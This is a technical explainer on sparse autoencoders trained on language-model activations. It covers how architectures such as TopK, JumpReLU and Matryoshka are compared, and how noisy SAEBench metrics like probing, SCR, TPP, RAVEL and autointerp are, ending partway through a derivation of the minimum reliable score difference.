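# Why sparse autoencoder benchmarks on language models struggle to separate architectural improvements

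## Sparse autoencoders and the missing answer key

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual numbers rarely have a meaning that a person could state. An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions, drawn from the many thousands it has learned, and researchers hope that each direction will stand for something recognisable, such as French text or legal language. Such a decomposition would help people trace how a model arrives at an output, or change its behaviour one concept at a time.

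Researchers have proposed many SAE designs since 2023, usually with evidence that the new design beats older ones. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has a list of what a language model represents to check an SAE against. Researchers rely on substitute scores instead.

### Features, latents and superposition

The case for SAEs starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction, called a feature, in the space of activation vectors. Each activation is the sum of the features for the concepts present, each multiplied by a strength. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) writes this as x = Dz, where x is an activation with m entries, the columns of the matrix D are p feature directions of length one, and the vector z holds their strengths. This formal version also requires p to be much larger than m, any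 two feature directions to be nearly perpendicular, and all but a few entries of z to be zero.

A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so when features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Storing features in overlapping directions is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small trained networks do this when features are sparse, although the features then interfere somewhat with each other.

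Suppose a model represents three features in two dimensions, with directions spaced equally around a circle: (1, 0) for French text, (−0.5, 0.87) for legal language and (−0.5, −0.87) for sport. (Two dimensions are too few for the directions to be nearly perpendicular, but nothing else changes.) A French text of strength 2 gives the activation (2, 0). We read the features back by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative values to zero. This leaves only French, at the right strength. A French legal text, with both features at strength 2, gives the activation (1, 1.73). The dot products are now 1, 1 and −2, so the readout finds the right two features but at half their strength, which illustrates why superposition works best when few features are present at once.

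An SAE learns a readout like this from data. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the general form, which in slightly simpler notation is:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation x by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and applies an activation function σ that leaves most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a latent. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a direction, which is its column of W_dec, and the output x̂ is the sum of these directions weighted by z. Training minimizes the loss L. Its first term is the squared distance between x and x̂, and S(z) is a penalty for using many latents, weighted by λ. (Some designs add an auxiliary term, for example to revive latents that never activate.) The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number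 of latents active on one input. If the SAE's latents are the three feature directions of the toy case, French text activates one latent and French legal text activates two, so L0 over that pair of inputs is 1.5.

An SAE latent may not match any feature of the model, and a latent that doesn't match can still improve reconstruction. Suppose the toy SAE gains a fourth latent with direction (0.5, 0.87), halfway between French and legal language, and keeps only the largest activation on each input. French legal text now activates the new latent at strength 2, and the decoder returns exactly (1, 1.73), whereas the three-latent version returned half of that. Plain French text is still reconstructed exactly. Reconstruction has improved and L0 has fallen from 1.5 to 1, but the model has no separate feature for French legal text. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*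 (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls this distortion feature composition and gives the example of a single latent for "red triangle" in place of one for red and one for triangle.

### What the architectures change

An SAE's architecture consists of its activation function, encoder and loss. The original design uses ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values. The penalty discourages large latent values as well as many active latents. If a latent's true strength is 2, the loss (2 − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's value and λ is the weight of the penalty, is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates the strength for any positive λ. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several later designs were first developed to avoid it.

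Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly instead of tuning λ to reach it.

A fixed k gives a trivial token as many latents as a complicated one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore apply the limit to a whole batch, keeping the n × k largest activations across n inputs during training. In one of their SAEs, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, an input's activations do not depend on the rest of the batch.

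Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the JumpReLU SAE, in which each latent has a learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, which avoids shrinkage. The penalty counts active latents directly. A small change in a threshold usually doesn't change that count, so ordinary training gets no signal from the penalty, and the designers use an approximate gradient near the threshold instead.

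Matryoshka SAEs change the loss by putting the latents in a fixed order and requiring the first 128, say, to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to the full set. This pushes the early latents to capture general concepts, because they must also work without the later ones. The design is meant to address feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a narrower one covers. For example, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found a latent for female words that stopped firing on "Lily" once the SAE had a latent for that name. The change makes reconstruction slightly worse.

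Costa and colleagues proposed Matching Pursuit SAEs, which have no separate encoder. The procedure finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what remains. They wanted an SAE that could find hierarchical features, which a single linear encoder may miss.

### Why nobody can count the features an SAE has found

To test an image classifier, people label a set of photographs and compare their labels with the classifier's. Its accuracy is the share of photographs on which the labels match. The equivalent for an SAE would be a list of the language model's features, with a record of when each one is present. With this ground truth, a researcher could count how many features the SAE had found and how many of its latents matched no feature.

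No such list exists for a language model, and we don't know how long it would be. The model's width is little guide, because *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that under the linear representation hypothesis the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. SAEs don't converge on a length either. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues cite earlier work in which, when the number of latents was doubled, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts the smaller SAE already had, but more sparsely.

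The list might not even consist of directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ over which representations count as the same. Costa and colleagues collect findings that fit the standard version poorly. For example, days of the week seem to occupy several dimensions together, and a small copying network has layered representations that no linear readout can reach. Researchers have ground truth when they generate activations from features they chose, but they then know the generator's features rather than a language model's.

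Without ground truth, researchers use proxy metrics, which should rise when an SAE has found more of the true features. The most common is reconstruction quality at a given L0. Gao and colleagues used it heavily but also explained why it cannot be the goal. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but researchers would learn nothing from it about the model's structure.

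### How researchers argue for a new design

Researchers introducing an architecture usually train the old and new designs on the same model at several values of L0, plot one or more proxy metrics against L0, and show that the new design scores better at the same L0.

In the BatchTopK paper, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda trained SAEs on one layer each of two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with k at 16, 32 and 64. They compared reconstruction error and how much the language model's predictions worsened when the SAE's output replaced the real activation. BatchTopK beat TopK on both models. It also beat JumpReLU on both measures in GPT-2 Small. In Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed better than JumpReLU at every sparsity but did less damage to predictions only at k = 16. The paper mentions no repeat training runs with different random seeds. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda did not assess interpretability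 directly, but they expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are alike. That is a reasonable guess, but it means the argument for the new design rests on reconstruction and prediction loss.

Matching L0 between designs is also difficult. A researcher can set L0 exactly in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but has to tune λ to approach a target L0 in a JumpReLU SAE. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda complain that the JumpReLU paper compared SAEs with significantly different sparsity as a result. Since almost every score changes with L0, a mismatch can be mistaken for an architectural improvement.

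The JumpReLU paper evaluated interpretability as well as reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents at several sites in Gemma 2 9B and found that JumpReLU's reconstruction was at least as good as TopK's, and often slightly better. People and language models then judged randomly chosen latents from the competing designs and found them similarly interpretable. The researchers reasonably took this as a sign that better reconstruction had not reduced interpretability. The result is equally an example of better reconstruction without a visible gain in interpretability, the property people want SAEs for.

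Better reconstruction sometimes comes with worse concept detection. David Chanin trained Matching Pursuit SAEs on language models and reported in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* that they all did worse than traditional designs at k-sparse probing, a test of how well a few latents can detect a labelled concept. He suspected that their better reconstruction came from degenerate solutions.

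### SAEBench

Researchers built SAEBench, now the standard test suite, because they were dissatisfied with reconstruction as the main metric. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released a trial version in December 2024, with a post in which they asked of all the recent designs, "how well do any of these improvements actually work?" The full version followed in March 2025. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that because no single metric is ideal, it is best to measure several properties that SAE users care about. They wanted the metrics to be deterministic, reproducible and fast enough to run within one to two hours per SAE.

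The suite has eight metrics. One is the familiar reconstruction score at a given sparsity. Autointerp measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when that latent fires. K-sparse probing and feature absorption measure how well latents match known concepts. The other four, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), RAVEL and unlearning, test whether altering some latents changes the intended concept and leaves others unchanged.

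Karvonen and colleagues trained and scored more than 200 SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. They covered seven architectures: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated (which separates the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strength) and P-annealing (which modifies the loss).

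Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual L0 range, despite reconstructing worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. However, their advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues wrote in their March 2025 update that it was "often difficult to differentiate" TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-annealing SAEs, which are all aimed mainly at reconstruction. They also withdrew their December finding that ReLU SAEs seemed to suffer less from absorption. After the team improved its training method, ReLU SAEs suffered the most. The team attributed the earlier result to a large share of latents that never fired.

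### The claim that the benchmarks are too noisy

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote in *SynthSAEBench* (February 2026) that benchmarks on language models are "often too noisy to differentiate architectural improvements", and that existing experiments on synthetic data are "too small-scale and unrealistic to provide meaningful comparisons". They responded by building a large synthetic dataset with known features. They offered little evidence that the language model benchmarks are too noisy. In an appendix, they plotted SCR, TPP and k-sparse probing scores for one group of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and pointed to the scatter. They added that training enough SAEs to average out the noise is often too expensive.

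In May, Chanin (2026) audited six of the suite's evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, including sae-probes, a larger version of k-sparse probing that was added to SAEBench after the suite's publication. The field advances through small comparisons, such as testing a new penalty or a modified activation function, and later work builds on whichever variant won. Chanin's concern is that if the scores cannot rank similar SAEs, researchers will pursue changes that only look better and miss real improvements. He concludes that researchers should not use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs, and that variants of one architecture are hard to separate even with sae-probes, the most reliable metric he tested.

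A score can vary so much by chance that a small gap between two SAEs means little. More seeds or more test data will help with that, but not when a score is steady and measures the wrong thing, as reconstruction does in the toy case with the French legal latent. Reconstruction scores mostly have this second problem. Most of the probing, ablation and explanation scores come closer to measuring feature quality but vary too much to rank similar SAEs. The audit finds both problems in SCR and TPP.

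Much of the case comes from Chanin, who wrote the audit alone, is the first of two authors on SynthSAEBench, and was one of fifteen on SAEBench, where he worked on the absorption metric. He knows SAEBench well, but he also has an alternative to promote. The audit's code and trained SAEs are public, so others can repeat it.

Karvonen and colleagues, the SAEBench team, had conceded part of the point a year earlier. They wrote that k-sparse probing "provides limited differentiation between architectures, widths, and sparsities", and that a shortage of labelled concepts left some metrics "relatively noisy". They recommended testing each design at several sparsities to avoid mistaking chance for progress. But they defended SCR and absorption, where hierarchical designs such as Matryoshka led by 30 to 40%, and the audit directly contradicts them on SCR. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a separate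 study of autointerp, supports the wider concern. Across two language models and four ways of scoring descriptions, it found that choices in the scoring procedure together affected the results more than the SAE's architecture did.

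## How each score is computed and where chance enters

To compute a SAEBench score, such as a probing accuracy of 0.76, the software samples texts, runs the language model on them and encodes the activations with the SAE. For most metrics, it then selects a few latents and trains a small classifier. A different sample of texts, or a different random start for the classifier, would give the same SAE a slightly different score. Researchers choose many settings by hand, such as the number of latents to select, and other reasonable choices would also change the score.

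### Reconstruction scores

The simplest score is mean squared error (MSE), the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over tokens. MSE depends on how large the activations are, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation, x̄. Explained variance is one minus that ratio:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

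Suppose the toy SAE with three latents receives two activations, (2, 0) from a French text and (1, 1.73) from a French legal text. It reconstructs the first exactly but outputs only half of the second, for a total squared error of 1. Each activation lies at a squared distance of 1 from their mean, for a total of 2, so the explained variance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Adding the fourth latent, which matched no feature, would raise the explained variance to 1.

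Loss recovered measures damage to the language model's predictions. It uses cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. SAEBench computes this loss for the unaltered model (H_orig), for the model with the SAE's output in place of the activation (H*), and for the model with zeros in place of the activation (H_0). Then:

loss recovered = (H* − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

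A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that raises the loss as much as replacing the activations with zeros scores 0. The zero baseline is weak because a model that loses a whole layer's activations predicts very badly. Suppose the loss is 2.5 with the original activations (H_orig) and 12 with zeros (H_0). An SAE that raises the loss to 2.6 scores 0.989, and one that raises it to 2.8 scores 0.968, so tripling the increase in loss lowers the score by only about 0.02. For example, Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, yet with the SAE in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

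Chance has little effect on any of these scores. Karvonen and colleagues compute loss recovered on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens, or 409,600 tokens. The standard error of an average is roughly how far the average over one sample tends to fall from the average over all possible data. If the error on single tokens varies by about as much as its mean, the standard error over 409,600 independent tokens is 1/√409,600 of the mean, or 0.16%. Tokens from the same sequence resemble each other, so the true figure is higher, but it would still be only 1.8% if each sequence counted as a single observation. Competing SAEs also process the same tokens, so an unusually hard text worsens all their scores, and its effect mostly cancels out when they are compared. These scores also don't require selecting latents, training a classifier or finding labelled concepts, which cause most of the chance variation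 in the other metrics.

### k-sparse probing

K-sparse probing requires labelled texts. Karvonen and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets: biographies labelled by profession, Amazon reviews labelled by product category and sentiment, parliamentary proceedings in several languages, source code in several programming languages, and news articles labelled by topic. Each task is to distinguish one class from the others, such as nurses from people in other professions.

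For each task, the software samples 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts and cuts each to 128 tokens. The SAE gives every latent a value at every token. The software averages these values over the text (mean pooling), which leaves one number z_i per latent i. It then computes, on the training texts:

d_i = |mean of z_i over positive texts − mean of z_i over negative texts|

SAEBench keeps the k latents with the largest d_i and fits a logistic regression, a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of their values. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the test texts. SAEBench covers k = 1, 2 and 5, and emphasizes k = 1 because a concept is easiest to interpret when a single latent represents it.

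Some of these steps are arbitrary. Mean pooling favours latents that fire throughout a text. A latent that fires at strength 6 on one informative word in a hundred averages 0.06, while a latent that fires at 0.5 on every word averages 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues tried using each latent's maximum instead, but kept the mean because it gave slightly higher accuracy. Ranking by d_i favours latents with large values, which are not always the most reliable, so the selected latent may not be the best classifier available.

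The selection is also partly random when two latents are nearly tied. Suppose latents A and B have true mean differences of 0.50 and 0.49, and each varies independently from text to text with a standard deviation of 1. With 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative training texts, the measured gap between them has a standard error of 0.045, more than four times the true gap, so B has the larger measured difference in about 41% of samples. If a classifier on A has an accuracy of 0.80 and one on B has 0.72, selecting B instead of A lowers the task's score by 0.08 and the average over 35 tasks by about 0.002. Near-ties matter less at k = 5, since both latents will often be selected, and they are probably more common in SAEs that spread one concept over several similar latents.

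In 2024, Gao and colleagues used an earlier version of this metric without the ranking step. For each of 61 binary datasets, they trained a separate classifier on every latent and recorded the lowest loss. They still called the metric "quite noisy" and suggested that more and better tasks would help. Scores do differ clearly with and without an SAE. All the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues tested beat a classifier that used k raw entries of the activation vector, which scored only 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B.

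### How precise an average over 35 tasks can be

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent test items is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.75 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.014. Roughly 95% of measured accuracies fall within two standard errors of the true value, so an SAE whose accuracy over all possible texts is 0.75 could easily score anywhere from 0.72 to 0.78 on one task. Averaging over 35 independent tasks divides the standard error by √35, to about 0.002.

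That second figure is too low because the tasks are related. SAEBench takes several tasks from each dataset, and an unusual sample of biographies can shift several profession scores in the same direction. If the errors on any two tasks have a correlation of r, the standard error of the average is 0.014 × √((1 + 34r)/35). A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 0.005. If the tasks were spread evenly over the five datasets and errors within each dataset were perfectly correlated, the average would be only as precise as one over five independent tasks, with a standard error of about 0.006.

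These figures cover only the variation from the choice of test texts. The training texts add more, because they affect which latents are selected and how the classifier is fitted. But two SAEs tested on the same texts share some of their error, so part of it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. I would treat 0.002 as a rough lower limit on the error in a single score.

The shortage of labelled concepts is a separate problem, and more test texts per task will not fix it. At k = 1, the 35 tasks test at most 35 latents, or about 0.05% of an SAE with 65,000. If a new design raises probing accuracy by 0.05 for one concept in ten, then on average 3.5 of the 35 tasks will benefit and the score will rise by 0.005, which is no larger than the standard error for mildly related tasks. The gain also depends on which concepts are labelled, since another list of 35 could easily include as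 few as one of the improved concepts or as many as six.

### sae-probes

The natural remedy is to test more concepts, and sae-probes does so with 113 datasets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) originally collected them for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to test whether classifiers built on SAE latents beat ordinary classifiers built on the activations. On average they did not. The tasks include deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a tweet is happy and whether a named athlete plays basketball. Chanin contrasts the 113 datasets with SAEBench's five, which somewhat overstates the difference because SAEBench gets 35 tasks from its five. The number of tasks roughly triples, though the range of subjects grows by more.

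Kantamneni and colleagues use a procedure similar to the one above, but they take the latents' values at the last token, when the model has read the whole text, instead of averaging over the text. They select k latents by the same mean difference and fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful latents towards zero. They choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation, testing ten strengths on held-out parts of the training data and keeping the best. They score the final classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The SAEBench version also reports accuracy.

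Chanin argues that cross-validation makes the result depend less on how the classifier was set up. That seems right for larger k, but with a single latent (k = 1) the penalty has little effect, so any gain in stability there probably comes from the number of tasks.

Individual sae-probes tasks can be noisier than SAEBench's own. Kantamneni and colleagues train on at most 1,024 examples where SAEBench uses 4,000, which makes the mean differences about twice as noisy, other things equal. Their test sets average 1,945 examples, but some have as few as 100. At an accuracy of 0.75, the standard error is 0.010 with 1,945 examples and 0.043 with 100. Over 113 independent tasks, the standard error of the average would be about 0.0009 if every test set had the average size. It is somewhat larger in practice because the small sets contribute most of the error. Some of the tasks are also related, and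 dataset names such as "nyc_borough_Manhattan" suggest that there are similar tasks for other boroughs. The software package, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, saves a separate result for each dataset, so researchers can compare two SAEs task by task and see whether a gain is spread widely or comes from a handful of tasks.

### SCR and TPP

SCR and TPP both measure how setting some of the SAE's latents to zero affects a linear classifier applied to the language model's activations. The software encodes an activation with the SAE, sets the chosen latents to zero, decodes the result and adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error. The new activation therefore differs from the original only by the contribution of those latents.

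One SCR test uses biographies of professors and nurses. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier trained to tell the professions apart will pick up gender as well. The software trains another classifier to detect gender, ranks the latents by how strongly they contribute to its output, and switches off the top n. It then tests the profession classifier on a balanced set, with men and women in both professions. If the SAE has isolated gender in those n latents, accuracy should rise. The score is the share of the possible improvement:

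SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

Here A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy before the change, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. Karvonen and colleagues use eight tests, four on pairs of professions with gender as the spurious signal and four on pairs of Amazon product categories with sentiment as the spurious signal.

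Dividing by the gap between A_oracle and A_base makes the noise larger. Suppose A_base is 0.60 and A_oracle is 0.95, and that switching off the latents corrects 15% of the 1,000 test texts and spoils 5%. Accuracy rises to 0.70, and the score is 0.10/0.35, or 0.29. The rise of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.014, so the score has a standard error of about 0.014/0.35, or 0.04. Averaging over eight independent tests reduces the standard error to 0.014, which is six times the figure for 35 independent probing tasks. It would be larger if the biased classifier had started closer to the oracle.

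Fitting the internal classifiers adds another kind of variation. In the biased training set, gender and profession each predict the label perfectly, so the data cannot determine how much the classifier relies on each. That depends instead on the starting weights, the order of the examples, the penalty and the batch size (the number of examples per training step). The classifier's reliance on gender affects SCR, because removing gender helps only to the extent that the classifier was using it. Chanin reports that both the L1 penalty and the batch size of these classifiers affect the scores. SAEBench fixes them at 0.001 and 16.

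The number of latents to switch off is also set by convention. Karvonen and colleagues focus on n = 20 because a person could still inspect that many by hand, while Chanin treats 10 as standard. The SAEBench team found that the relative performance of the architectures was consistent from 5 to 50 latents but not at 500.

TPP drops the need for two correlated labels. It uses five professions from the biographies and five product categories from the reviews, and trains one classifier per class. For each class i, the software finds the n latents that contribute most to that class's classifier, switches them off and measures the accuracy of all five classifiers in the group. If A_j is the normal accuracy of the classifier for class j, and A_i,j is its accuracy without the latents for class i, the score is:

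TPP = mean over i of (A_i − A_i,i) − mean over i ≠ j of (A_j − A_i,j)

The score is the average damage to the intended classifier minus the average damage to the others. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would make a good SAE's score negative, but the published scores are positive.) If all five classifiers start at 0.95, and switching off the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier to 0.91 and the others by an average of 0.01, dentists contribute 0.03 to the score.

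Scores this small are typical when n is small, because a classifier that works on the full activation can draw on many directions, and removing ten latents leaves most of them in place. Chanin obtained an average TPP score of 0.025 with ten latents on a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. An error of 0.01 would be minor in a probing accuracy of 0.75, but it is 40% of a score of 0.025. SAEs that all score between 0 and 0.05 can differ by at most 0.05, so an error of 0.01 can easily hide the gaps between them. The first term of the formula is also computed from only ten accuracy drops, one for each class in the two datasets.

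### RAVEL

RAVEL tests whether a fact in the language model can be edited without changing related facts. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, the edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The entities are cities, with a country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates, with a country of birth, field and gender. SAEBench keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate, since there is no point in editing a fact that the model gets wrong.

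The software encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and copies some of Tokyo's latent values into Paris's. A learned binary mask determines which latents to copy. The software trains this mask on 7,000 examples, half of which reward changing the target attribute and half of which reward leaving the others alone. It then decodes the edited latents, puts the result back into the language model and lets the model complete the prompt. On 3,000 test examples, the cause score measures how often the target attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how well the other attributes survive. The disentangle score is their average:

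disentangle = (cause + isolation) / 2

Training the mask is the main random step. One training run may produce a mask that copies slightly more latents than another, which tends to raise the cause score and lower the isolation score. The disentangle score is the average of the two, so these changes partly cancel, and it can vary much less between runs than either score alone.

Karvonen and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the edit in SCR and TPP, but not in RAVEL, because there it often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02. Either choice is defensible, but leaving the error out means that an SAE's reconstruction quality can affect its RAVEL score, and a difference of 0.02 is as large as many gaps that researchers want to interpret.

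### Autointerp

Autointerp needs no labelled concepts, because a language model describes the latents. SAEBench picks 1,000 latents at random from those that fire, so dead latents (ones that never fire) don't lower an SAE's score here. It collects the chosen latents' activations on two million tokens of text. To get a description of each latent, it shows GPT-4o mini some of the sequences that activate the latent most, plus others drawn with a preference for strong activations, and marks the tokens where the latent fires.

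In a second call, the model receives only the description and 14 new sequences in random order, and predicts which sequences activate the latent. Ten of the sequences come from random text, two activate the latent very strongly, and two are again drawn with a preference for strong activations. The latent's score is the share of correct predictions, and the SAE's score is the average over its 1,000 latents.

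The ten random sequences rarely activate the latent, so a judge that always answered "no" would score about 10/14, or 0.71. The useful range of the metric is therefore closer to 0.71–1 than to 0–1. A single prediction changes a latent's score by 0.07, so the score of any one latent is very rough. The average over many latents is much more precise. Assuming a plausible standard deviation of 0.12 across latents' scores, the standard error over 1,000 latents is about 0.004. The judge also adds some variation, since a language model may describe the same latent or judge the same sequence differently on another run.

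To separate these sources, Chanin also ran a version that tests the same 1,000 latents every time, which leaves only the judge's variation. This works well for studying the judge, but it doesn't solve the sampling problem when comparing two SAEs. Latent 17 in one SAE has no counterpart in another, so the researcher still has two separate samples, each covering 1.5% of the latents if the SAEs have 65,000. Fixing the samples keeps the sampling error the same in every run but doesn't remove it.

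### Absorption and unlearning

SAEBench measures absorption with the first letters of words. The software trains a classifier for each letter on the language model's activations, and uses k-sparse probing to find the SAE's main latents for that letter. It starts with the best one and adds another whenever this raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Then, for each test token that the classifier gets right, it measures how much each latent contributes along the classifier's direction. If the main latents do not account for the whole signal and others make up the difference, the score for that token is:

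absorption = (contribution of other latents) / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

If the token is "short", the latent for "starts with S" contributes 1, and a latent for the word "short" contributes 3, then the absorption score is 0.75. SAEBench averages this score over tokens and reports one minus the average, so that a higher score is better.

The cut-off of 0.03 creates another kind of near-tie. A latent counts as a main latent if it raises F1 by 0.031 but not if it raises it by 0.029, so a small change in the training sample can move its whole contribution from one side of the fraction to the other. The cut-offs have also changed between versions. In the December 2024 version, Karvonen and colleagues counted a latent as absorbing only if it supplied at least 40% of the signal, but the 2025 version has no such minimum. All the evidence concerns spelling, which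 may not be typical of other concepts.

For the unlearning metric, the software finds latents that fire on texts about dangerous biology but seldom on ordinary text, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. It tries 16 combinations of settings and reports the lowest accuracy on biology questions among those that preserve at least 99% of the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects. The lowest of several noisy results is usually low partly by chance, so this procedure overstates every SAE's performance to some degree, by an amount that varies. Chanin left both absorption and unlearning out of the audit, because absorption diagnoses one specific failure and unlearning requires chat models, whereas the other metrics use base models.

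### Why a repeatable score can still be imprecise

Karvonen and colleagues wanted the metrics to be deterministic, so the software has to fix the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices. With the same seed, the software draws the same texts, starts its classifiers from the same weights and picks the same latents for autointerp, so two laboratories that evaluate the same SAE should get the same score.

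A fixed seed makes a score repeatable without making it more precise. Another seed would have produced a different set of texts and a different winner among nearly tied latents. Fixing the seed hides this variation, so a score printed to three decimal places looks more certain than it is.

Fixing the seed is still useful because it makes bugs easier to find and evaluates competing SAEs on the same test texts, which removes some of the noise from a comparison. Some noise remains because each SAE has its own latents and therefore its own near-ties, which a particular draw of training texts may resolve well for one SAE and badly for the other.

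A fixed seed can even do harm when researchers use the benchmark to develop a design. If they try twenty settings and keep the one with the highest score, they partly select for a good match with one set of texts. Rerunning the benchmark with the same seed would reproduce the gain, including the part due to luck.

The software's documentation, *SAE Bench*, warns that some evaluations may give slightly different results when the batch size changes, for example when training a binary mask, and recommends the same batch size for every SAE in a comparison. By default, some evaluations also store the language model's activations on disk for later use, so Chanin turned this storage off when rerunning the metrics with new seeds, to keep each run independent.

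## Scoring the same SAE again: how large a gap must be

The most direct way to measure how much chance affects a score is to rescore the same SAE with a different random seed. Because the SAE has not changed, any difference between the scores comes from the evaluation. Chanin calls this spread reseed noise and measured it for six SAEBench evaluations.

He ran each evaluation with five different seeds on a widely used Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a JumpReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents.

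### Five scores for one SAE

The table gives results for six of the scores. The last column shows the smallest gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| k-sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
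| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Relative to the mean, the noise in TPP with 50 latents (23%) is about a hundred times the noise in sae-probes (0.2%).

Some of this pattern is expected from how the scores are computed. The standard deviation of SAEBench's own probing metric fell from 0.009 with one latent to 0.005 with two and 0.003 with five, as it should if near-ties between latents cause much of the noise. In RAVEL, the standard deviation was 0.019 for the cause score and 0.018 for the isolation score. If the two varied independently, their average, the disentangle score, would have a standard deviation of 0.013. It was only 0.001, so a run that gained on one score must have lost almost exactly as much on the other.

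The autointerp results are less clear. Testing the same 1,000 latents every time halved the standard deviation, from 0.004 to 0.002, which suggests that the choice of latents causes most of the noise. But on a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, fixing the latents made no visible difference.

Chanin repeated the study on three more SAEs, including that smaller one, which has about 16,000 latents. The other two came from GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B and had about 32,000 latents each. On all four SAEs, the noise in autointerp and both kinds of probing was about 1% of the mean or less. The same was true of RAVEL's disentangle score on the two Gemma SAEs, the only ones for which SAEBench supports RAVEL.

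The noise in SCR and TPP varied much more between SAEs. With 50 latents, TPP's standard deviation was 0.021 and 0.025 on the two Gemma SAEs but 0.006 on GPT-2 Small and 0.003 on Llama. With 500 latents, SCR's ranged from 0.007 on Llama to 0.060 on GPT-2 Small. Chanin writes that reseed noise varies up to about twofold between the four SAEs, which holds for SCR with 10 latents, but the largest differences above are about eightfold. Two standard deviations estimated from five runs each can differ threefold by chance when the true values are equal, but chance is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. A researcher working on another language model should therefore measure the noise in SCR and TPP again rather than use the figures in the table.

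### From a standard deviation to a threshold

Suppose that a researcher scores SAEs A and B once each, with different seeds. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score over all possible seeds, and assume that it is the same for both SAEs. The variances of independent quantities add, even when one quantity is subtracted from the other, so:

Var(A − B) = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

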